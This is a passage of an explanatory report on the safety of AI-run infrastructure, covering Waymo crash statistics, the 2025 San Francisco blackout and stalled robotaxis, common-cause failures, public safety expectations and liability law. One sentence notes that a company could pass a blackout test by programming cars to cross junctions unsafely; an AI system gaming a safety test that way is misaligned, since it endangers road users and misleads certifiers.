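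*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that such estimates are inaccurate when crashes are few, because they use the normal distribution. This matters little for a 20% improvement, where about 100 deaths would be expected over the required mileage, but it matters for large improvements. For a car that is 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed even with a perfect record. The Poisson distribution, which suits rare events, gives about 580 million. If driverless cars are far safer than people, showing it could therefore take hundreds of millions of miles rather than billions, but no company could drive 580 million miles before its first release.

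### The robotaxi record in 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The table shows the number of crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in that number.

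| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

An earlier round of this work has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The research is Waymo's own, so it is not independent, although peer reviewers checked its method.

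Teoh and colleagues at IIHS provide the best outside check on Waymo's safety. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal highway safety agency and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. With only 64 crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The study is a preprint under journal review.

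Insurance claims provide similar evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. They had 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety equipment.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's own figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in reports from all operators, so it needs no mileage data but can't show how often any company's cars crash. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck another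 vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck it. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes during turns across oncoming traffic also made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

These results apply only to Waymo. As Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains, other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

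### Disputes about the comparison

Crash risk varies greatly from street to street. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a comparison with the wrong streets could make robotaxis look much safer or more dangerous than they are. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human figures for each part of a city by how much of its own driving happens there. Teoh and colleagues compared whole urban areas without this adjustment and still found a large reduction, which suggests that the adjustment alone doesn't explain Waymo's results. Their weaker result for San Francisco may partly reflect the lack of matching, since robotaxis there spend much of their time on dense streets where all drivers crash more.

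Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, because nobody has data on how many miles people drive at each hour. Jang cites a 2024 study in which Abdel-Aty and Ding found automated cars 5.25 times as likely as human-driven ones to have an accident at dawn or dusk. Their data mix driverless cars with cars that have driver assistance, so the figure may not hold for robotaxis, but Waymo's overall average can't rule out a weakness at those hours. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so its record can't support a claim about winter driving in Chicago.

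Human drivers don't report about a third of their injury crashes, while robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes estimated to go unreported, and critics can fairly object that this is a national estimate applied to a few cities. Without the adjustment, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers falls from 82% to about 74%. The figures for serious-injury crashes and airbag deployments don't use this adjustment. Under-reporting therefore can't explain all of Waymo's advantage.

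An objection that is harder to answer is that robotaxis often carry nobody, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen as much as crashes that injure someone. This is a good answer for the crash rate, and it means that airbag figures are a better guide to how well the car drives than injury figures, which are more useful for showing how many people get hurt.

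Waymo holds most of the evidence about the safety of its cars, because it counts its own miles and writes its own crash reports. A company in that position can leave out important facts. Federal regulators penalised Cruise in 2024 because its first reports of a crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo replies that companies have a legal duty to report crashes and that anyone can download its mileage and case lists. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who could think of nothing obvious that Waymo was withholding, though he agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis. Faking the totals would also be hard, because Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as that of human drivers.

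Judgements about who caused a crash are less reliable than the crash counts. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. Reviews like this rely heavily on the operator's written accounts. Jang had a language model read such accounts. In 26 of the crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised this in only 7. Independent access to the video would settle many of these cases.

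Some critics accept that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers but think that standard is too low. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard, and the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A city that wants a comparison with attentive drivers can still make one for single decisions in simulation, where an attentive driver's reaction time is easy to model.

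The evidence is weakest on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, too few for a meaningful comparison, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It points out that its serious-injury figures include deaths and that its cars don't speed or drive drunk. This makes fewer deaths likely if driverless cars kill people in the same kinds of crash as human drivers do. That assumption could be wrong if one bad update reached the whole fleet overnight. The 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of the software. Before releasing a new version, Waymo judges its safety with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than with those miles. UN Regulation No. 185 also requires a safety case.

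## Checking how one system's failure spreads to the others

When a city loses power, its lifts stop, its traffic signals go dark, and a driverless taxi that is unsure about a dark junction may wait for advice. Each response is reasonable by itself, but together they can hinder rescues. When San Francisco lost much of its power on 20 December 2025, the fire service, which frees people from stopped lifts during outages, found robotaxis blocking its way.

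Nobody certifies that combination, because each approver examines only one system. *SoK*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), defines "cross-system cascade risk" as the possibility that a local AI failure spreads to other systems through the services, data or software they depend on. It recommends mapping these dependencies as one defence. The map is just as useful when the first failure has nothing to do with AI, as in San Francisco.

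### A dependency table

For each system, engineers list what it needs from the others, how long it can keep working without each of these, and what happens after that. The times below are typical values, which an assessor should replace with measurements.

| System | What it needs | How long it copes without it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Grid power | Not at all, unless it has a rescue battery | It stops, perhaps between floors |
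| Lift | Clear roads for rescuers | The alarm and emergency lighting often last about an hour | Passengers wait in the dark and can't call from the lift |
| Traffic signal | Grid power | Not at all, or a few hours with a battery | It goes dark and road users take turns |
| Traffic signal, once dark | Road users who can take turns | Minutes in heavy traffic | The junction jams until police direct traffic |
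| Grid | Predictable demand, for example from charging cars | Seconds to minutes, while reserves respond | Relays disconnect customers |
| Grid | Clear roads for firefighters and repair crews | Depends on the damage | The outage lasts longer |
| Robotaxi | Working signals | As long as it can judge each junction itself | It asks remote staff |
| Robotaxi | Remote staff and a mobile network | Depends on the design | It may stand still in a traffic lane |
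| Robotaxi | Grid power for charging | Several hours | It has to park |

The most dangerous case is an event that disables both a service and its fallback. A passenger in a stopped lift needs rescuers, who need clear roads. A robotaxi blocking the road may not move until remote staff respond, and they reach it over a mobile network that also depends on the grid. Mobile masts often have batteries that last a few hours, so the network can fail long after the traffic signals do, and an exercise that ends after 30 minutes would miss the later failure.

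### The San Francisco outage

According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E started a blackout in San Francisco at 1:09 pm on a Saturday. About 130,000 customers lost power, nearly a third of the city. The earlier blackouts of 2003 and 2025 spread from one part of a grid to the next, but this one stayed local and caused further trouble on the streets.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns to cross. A car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the staff advise the car but don't drive it. Waymo (2026) added in its response to the state regulator that the car waits until someone answers.

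The timeline below combines that response with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the city's transport agency and emergency services. The mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The power fails |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
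| About 3 pm | Waymo's own depots lose power, and it starts recalling cars |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and warn robotaxi companies to keep away, but a Waymo car blocks one crew |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
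| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the most reports of incidents |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out. It says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The county transport authority, SFCTA, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

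More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the other cars. That percentage doesn't show how much disruption the stops caused, because a car that blocked a street for 40 minutes and then drove on counts as resolved. The total number of stops overstates the trouble at dark signals because, as Waymo points out, it includes ordinary congestion. To judge the harm, outsiders would need to know how long each stop lasted and where it happened. Waymo at first withheld even the total as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had per car.

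SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more calls than usual, phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA accepts that it can't use its records to separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the outage. The delays to the ambulance and the fire crews are stronger evidence than the totals, because the records give a time and a place for each.

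### What went wrong, according to Waymo and its critics

Waymo told the regulator that the number of requests had slowed its staff's answers. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that, just after the outage, a spokesperson had also mentioned its effect on "local connectivity". The cause matters because extra staff can't help a car that has no connection. Waymo didn't explain in its response why the surge came about four hours into the outage. Unlit junctions may have become harder for the cars to judge after sunset, which is at about 5 pm there in December, but this is a guess.

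Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called Waymo's trouble during the power outage an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal highway safety agency, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Waymo said that the scale of the outage was a novel challenge and that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller ones.

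The critics have the better case. A long power cut is foreseeable in a city that expects earthquakes, and there had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text. The timeline also supports Koopman's point about suspending earlier, because reports of incidents peaked after the suspension. Cancelling new rides doesn't remove cars already on the street.

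Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there ask for confirmation less often. This is sensible, but the confirmations were there to catch mistakes, and a car that asks less often gets fewer corrections. To judge the change, a certifier needs to know how often remote staff told cars not to go before the change.

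### How remote help becomes overloaded

The number of remote staff who are busy at any moment is, on average:

staff busy = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 800 asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute, an average of about 1.3 staff are busy at any time (800 × 0.1 × 1/60). Requests arrive irregularly, so the company needs some spare capacity, but five people could answer about 99% of them immediately. In a blackout, each car might ask every ten minutes, and the company would then need 80 people (800 × 6 × 1/60).

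Suppose 20 people are on duty to answer the cars' requests, enough for 15 times the ordinary workload. Together they answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer only once every 40 minutes. Each car drives for about ten of those minutes and stands still for the other 30, so about 600 cars are stationary at any moment.

Planning for average demand fails here because it assumes that cars need help for unrelated reasons. Cummings says the outage shows the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that a California bill would limit how many cars one remote operator may monitor. In this example, the limit would have to be ten cars per person, which would leave about 78 of the 80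 staff idle on a normal day. The 80 staff could not help the cars if the mobile network failed.

A certifier should therefore ask what happens if every car requests help within the same ten minutes and nobody answers. To pass, each car should cross the junction safely without help, or park clear of junctions, tram tracks and fire stations within a fixed time, such as three minutes. The company can simulate the whole fleet on a map of the real streets, then check a few cars on a test track with their mobile connections switched off. The test has to count unsafe crossings as well as stops, because otherwise a company could pass by programming its cars to cross when it isn't safe.

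### What California changed in 2026

In April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that address some of these failures. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and report when their cars become immobilised. When emergency officials close an area, the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

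The 30-second rule deals directly with dispatchers left on hold. The two-minute rule is weaker because it sets a deadline for the company to send the instruction, not for the cars to leave. A car that has lost its connection won't receive the instruction.

The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service, has done less about emergencies. SFMTA asked it to require emergency plans and joint exercises that grow with the fleet, while Waymo argued that the outage raised no issue for the new rules to address. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers topics including permits and airports, but not emergency planning. It has no legal effect until the commission approves it. In August the commission had approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across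 California*).

The DMV's new rules also let it limit a fleet's size and where it drives. In November it barred Waymo, a large operator, from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

### One fault in thousands of units

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several units fail together. Worn contacts, by contrast, stop lifts independently. If each of 10,000 lifts stops because of a worn contact once every ten years, there are about 1,000 breakdowns a year, or three a day, in different buildings. A software fault that stops all 10,000 lifts on the same morning once every ten years causes the same average number of breakdowns a year. But if 50 technicians each restart one lift an hour, day and night, they need more than eight days to restart them all.

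Shared causes also undermine calculations that multiply small probabilities. Imagine a fire station with two exit lanes, each blocked by a stopped robotaxi 0.1% of the time. If the stops are independent, both lanes are blocked for one millionth of the time, or about 30 seconds a year. If one stop in ten comes from a cause that halts every car, the result is very different:

chance both are blocked ≈ shared fraction × chance one is blocked = 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

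This is about 53 minutes a year, or 100 times as long. Fixing faults that affect only one car would hardly reduce it.

Cars running the same AI model and update are likely to hesitate in the same situations. Human drivers also share some causes of failure, such as fog, but at a dark junction some of them hesitate and others go.

On 31 March 2026 at least 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, and police cited a "system failure" (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a Chinese commentary (凤凰网科技, 2026), says the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud service and were designed to stop where they were. Several vehicles ran into the back of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months (San Vicente, *La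 Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). The commentary adds that a draft mandatory standard would require cars to control themselves safely when the network or remote help fails.

A city that licenses two companies may still see both fail at once. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared data, models, cloud providers or update channels can expose otherwise separate organisations to the same failure. A city should ask both companies what they share, including the mobile network. Shared software lets a maker correct every unit quickly, but only while the units are connected. Releasing updates in stages limits how far a new fault spreads, but does not protect against a fault that every version already contains.

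### Checks across the systems

Five checks cover most of the dependency table:

- The city, the utility, the fire service, lift companies and robotaxi operators rehearse a long outage together, including the phone calls.
- Each operator tests the loss of power and the mobile network at the same time, for long enough to drain the batteries.
- The operator limits how many units may stop in one area. For example, if five cars are stationary within 500 metres, the others stay out and the service there pauses automatically.
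- Every unit has a fallback that needs no remote help, and firefighters can move a stopped car themselves.
- Engineers also test the return of power. If 10,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts restart in the same second, they add 70 megawatts of demand at once. Random delays of up to half an hour spread this to about 2.3 megawatts a minute. A learned signal controller should restart on a fixed timing plan, because the queues may look like nothing in its training data.

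A company can test its own dependencies even though, as makers can fairly object, nobody can test a whole city. No exercise reproduces a hundred thousand frightened drivers, and a company can't switch off real traffic signals as an experiment. The table lists nine dependencies, so testing the loss of each one and then of every pair takes 9 + 36 = 45 tests. In one of the paired tests, the traffic signals are dark and remote staff don't answer.

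Any list will miss some combinations of failures. This is the best reason for a limit on stopped cars, since it works whatever made them stop. No single maker can run the joint exercises, so the city or state has to organise them. Small outages also provide evidence if companies disclose where their cars stopped and for how long.

Waymo says it introduced its confirmation procedure during its early deployment and is now adapting the procedure to its current scale. A regulator could also require a company to repeat the unanswered-request test before each large increase in its fleet, and refuse the increase if the existing cars can't clear the road.

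## Designing for what ordinary users expect

When the signals at a junction go dark, drivers can still cross because most of them expect the same thing of each other. California and many other American states require them to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Under Britain's Highway Code, they should treat it as an unmarked junction, where nobody has priority. In Germany, they follow the priority signs beside the signals. Drivers rarely practise the local convention, and at night some don't notice an unlit signal at all. The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco had the four-way-stop rule in their software, but the people behind them expected a car at the front of a queue to take its turn.

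Engineers therefore have to find out what people expect before a learned controller changes it.

### What people rely on without training

Nobody takes a course before using a lift or a socket. The table lists what people assume and how AI can change it.

| System | What people assume | What AI can change | Who may have trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | The door won't crush them, and a button inside selects the floor | A panel in the lobby assigns a car, which has no floor buttons inside | Blind passengers, and anyone who follows a friend into the wrong car |
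| Traffic signal | Green means that crossing traffic has red, and the lights follow their usual order | The order and the length of each green vary | Regular users, and blind pedestrians who listen to the traffic |
| Electricity | Power stays on, and an appliance runs when someone switches it on | A program delays the appliance or turns it down | People who depend on heating or medical equipment |
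| Car | It does what its driver or maker says | There is no driver to look at, or the car steers but still needs supervision | Pedestrians, and drivers new to the system |

Destination panels in lobbies don't need AI, but they help by giving a learned dispatcher each passenger's floor before it chooses a lift car. They also create new problems. If one person enters the floor for a group of six, the dispatcher may count one passenger and send a car without enough room. Someone who feels unsafe with another passenger can't press a button inside the car to get out at the next floor.

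A traffic signal with no regular cycle can't show an accurate countdown unless the controller fixes the end of each green light in advance. The designer can require it to do this ten seconds ahead. This makes the signal somewhat less efficient, because the controller can't react to a car that arrives during those ten seconds, but it gives pedestrians a countdown they can rely on.

The simplest protection on a remotely controlled appliance is a button that overrides the program and works without a network connection. A car owner who agrees to flexible charging also needs to know how full the battery will be at 7 am, because she will plan her journey around that.

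Pedestrians often look at a driver to check that he has seen them. They can also judge from the car's movement, so a driverless car should brake early enough for someone at the kerb to notice. A light that signals "you may cross" is riskier, because it can indicate only what that car will do, and a pedestrian may take it to mean that traffic in the next lane will stop too.

### When lifts lost their operators

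Manufacturers were selling push-button lifts by about 1900, mainly for houses and small blocks of flats. Offices and department stores kept operators for another half-century. Early push-button lifts answered one call at a time, which was useless in a busy building, and passengers were used to having someone in charge. Some are said to have walked into an automatic lift, found no operator and walked out again, although there seems to be no survey from the time showing how common this was.

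In September 1945 a strike by lift operators and other building workers in New York kept many office workers from reaching their desks. The strike gave building owners a reason besides wages to automate. In 1950 Otis installed a group of lifts that needed no operators in a Dallas office building, and over the next two decades most operators' jobs disappeared.

Besides moving the lift, the operator stopped it level with the floor, closed the gate, watched for late arrivals, called out the floors and stayed with the passengers during a breakdown. Automatic levelling, door locks and door detectors took over the first three of these duties. For the rest, manufacturers provided clearly labelled buttons, a stop switch, and a telephone or intercom. Many newer lifts have no stop switch for passengers, partly because a lift stopped between floors traps everyone in it.

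Supporters of driverless cars often cite this history to predict that the public will get used to them too. The comparison is fair for robotaxi passengers, who were not driving before either. But lift passengers already had good reason to trust the equipment when the operators left. Elevator World credits the safety gear of 1853 with raising public confidence enough for the industry to grow quickly, and the gear worked with or without an operator. A driverless car has no equivalent protection, and it also puts pedestrians at risk, who have no intercom or stop switch.

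The history is more useful for designing systems than for forecasting acceptance. A robotaxi company can list everything a taxi driver does, including helping with a wheelchair, noticing a trapped coat and refusing to stop in a dangerous place, and then decide who or what will do each job. As a forecast, the history mostly suggests that acceptance can take decades and depends on wages and strikes as well as fear.

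### How safe people want machines to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, asking 239 about human-driven cars and 260 about self-driving ones. Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they would accept each one. The researchers fitted a curve for each group and compared the risks that an equal share of people would accept. Half the respondents accepted about 1 death per 476,000 people a year from human driving, but only 1 per 2 million from self-driving cars:

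required safety ratio = 2,000,000 / 476,000 ≈ 4.2

One survey found that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human drivers, and this held across different shares of the public. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a similar ratio for deaths.

The ratio deserves more weight than the absolute figures. China's actual rate was about 1 death per 5,300 people a year, so half the respondents said they would accept human driving only if it became about 90 times safer. People evidently tolerate far more risk from cars than they say they would accept. The 2019 survey's other result, that half the respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about a hundred times safer than current traffic, calls for the same caution.

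In another experiment, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. If this holds more widely, reassuring messages will help less than evidence that the car drives well.

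*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies of 4,566 people in the United States. In the first, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of average drivers' accidents. The median respondent also estimated that accidents would fall by 66% if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated their own driving more highly demanded a safer car.

The second study used rankings instead of percentages of accidents avoided. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. In the third study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. The researchers told half of these participants that most people overrate themselves. This lowered their opinion of their own driving and the level of safety they wanted from a human driver, but had no detectable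 effect on the level they wanted from a self-driving car.

All these surveys asked about hypothetical cars, and Shariff and colleagues accept that people may behave differently when they can buy or ride in one. They cite polls by the American Automobile Association in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In the association's early 2025 survey, about six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in one, and 13% said they would trust it.

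Fear was roughly as common in 2025 as in 2017, even though robotaxis had driven tens of millions of miles by then. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe on that measure. This already exceeds the ratio that respondents in China and South Korea asked for, but Waymo can't yet show the same for deaths. Few people know these figures, and most have never ridden in a robotaxi.

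### Whether stricter demands are reasonable

The argument against strict safety demands is that waiting leads to more deaths. A RAND study cited by Shariff and colleagues estimated that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Early cars would prevent some crashes immediately and collect data to improve later ones. On this view, people who refuse a slightly safer car because they overrate their own driving are making a mistake that also endangers others.

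Many drivers who believe they are safer than average may be right. Suppose nine out of ten drivers each have one crash a decade and the tenth has eleven. The average is two, so a car that is 10% safer than average would have 1.8. If all ten drivers switch to it, the total falls from 20 crashes to 18, but nine of them have 80% more crashes than before. If only the dangerous driver switches, the total falls to 10.8. The car would have to be at least twice as safe as the average before the other nine had a safety reason to use it.

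Strict demands also protect against weak evidence. Showing that a car is 10% safer than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula used earlier for deaths. A car whose maker believes it is 10% safer could easily be more dangerous, and nobody would know for years.

People also react especially badly when a safety device causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, even though the second carried less total risk. Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that releasing barely safer cars could provoke a reaction that delays better ones, so regulators can't ignore how people respond to this kind of harm.

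It is therefore reasonable to demand a clear margin of improvement while a technology is new, and regulators can relax that demand as evidence accumulates. Demanding a hundredfold improvement is unreasonable because it would leave the driving to humans, who fall much further short of the same standard.

### Trusting too much and blaming the wrong person

Distrust can quickly become overtrust. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of anxious passengers who relax soon after getting into an automated car and then trust it too much. Overtrust rarely matters for a robotaxi passenger, but it can be fatal for someone supervising a Level 2 car.

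Marketing adds to drivers' confusion. In 2015 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that new steering software almost allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but in the same remarks he said they must keep them on it. The term "hands-free" is also confusing, because it describes what drivers may stop doing but omits that they must keep watching the road. If the same car also has a Level 3 mode, in which drivers may look away, a small dashboard symbol may be the only indication of whether they may read or must watch the road.

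When an AI-controlled system fails, the person nearest to it tends to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

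Elish finds a similar problem in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure counts as the pilot's, not the equipment's. Yet research has long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly after a period of watching.

After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone and bore some blame, but Elish argues that her employer had given her a task that people are known to do badly. The idea doesn't excuse every operator, and Elish gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. By the time the press reported the overdoses, months of inquiry had already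 traced the fault to the software.

If a safety argument names a person as a safeguard, engineers should test, before any accident, whether someone who has been bored for an hour can do that job. If that person fails, the system has one fewer safeguard than its designers claim.

### How the law treats expectations

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect".

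The Directive now expressly treats software as a product. It also covers electricity and equipment built into a building or road, such as lifts and signal controllers. A voltage surge that starts a fire fits the definition easily, but a blackout is harder to fit because the harm comes from a lack of electricity.

According to the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, courts must judge what the public at large may expect, not what one individual hopes for. But they must also consider the needs of the product's intended users and foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. Warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a carmaker can't rely only on a manual that tells drivers to pay attention. However, a court may reduce an injured driver's compensation if the driver was at fault.

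A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, for example through learning, stays liable for the harm it causes. Makers can normally defend themselves by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software or updates under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This partly offsets the AI Act's incentive to leave an older door sensor's model unchanged.

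The Directive also helps people who can't explain how a network works. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court must then presume the defect or the link unless the maker proves otherwise. Makers keep one important defence, which is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. For software they still control, the period covered by that test extends beyond the sale.

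Britain has chosen a human benchmark for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for authorised self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for their use to make British roads safer overall (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government had considered this benchmark earlier and kept it after reviewing consultation responses, according to its *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation*.

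This is stricter than matching the average driver and closer to what people say in surveys that they want, but careful drivers have no known crash rate to compare with. The second aim partly makes up for this, because the government can check it against national casualty figures.

*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. One draft principle is that the vehicles follow traffic law and the Highway Code. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* reports deliberative research, in which members of the public discuss the subject at length before giving their views. This method suits the subject better than a slider in an online survey, because few people have thought about accident rates before.

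The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and restricts marketing that could mislead people about what a car can do.

### A crossing that gets shorter

At the crossing over the 12-metre main road described earlier, the side road's green has lasted 30 seconds for years, with the walk signal lit for the first 20. A woman who walks at 0.8 metres per second needs 15 seconds to cross. She has learned that she can start 12 seconds after the walk signal appears and finish 3 seconds before the green ends.

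The city then installs a learned controller, which ends the side road's green once its queue has cleared. One evening the controller ends the green at the 17-second minimum, with the walk signal lit for only 7 seconds. The signals take another 5.1 seconds to change, so the main road gets green at 22.1 seconds. The woman started crossing at 12 seconds, as usual, and is still almost 4 metres from the kerb.

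The pedestrian broke a rule by stepping off 5 seconds after the walk signal had gone out. But on most days the green still lasts 30 seconds, and her habit of stepping off late works.

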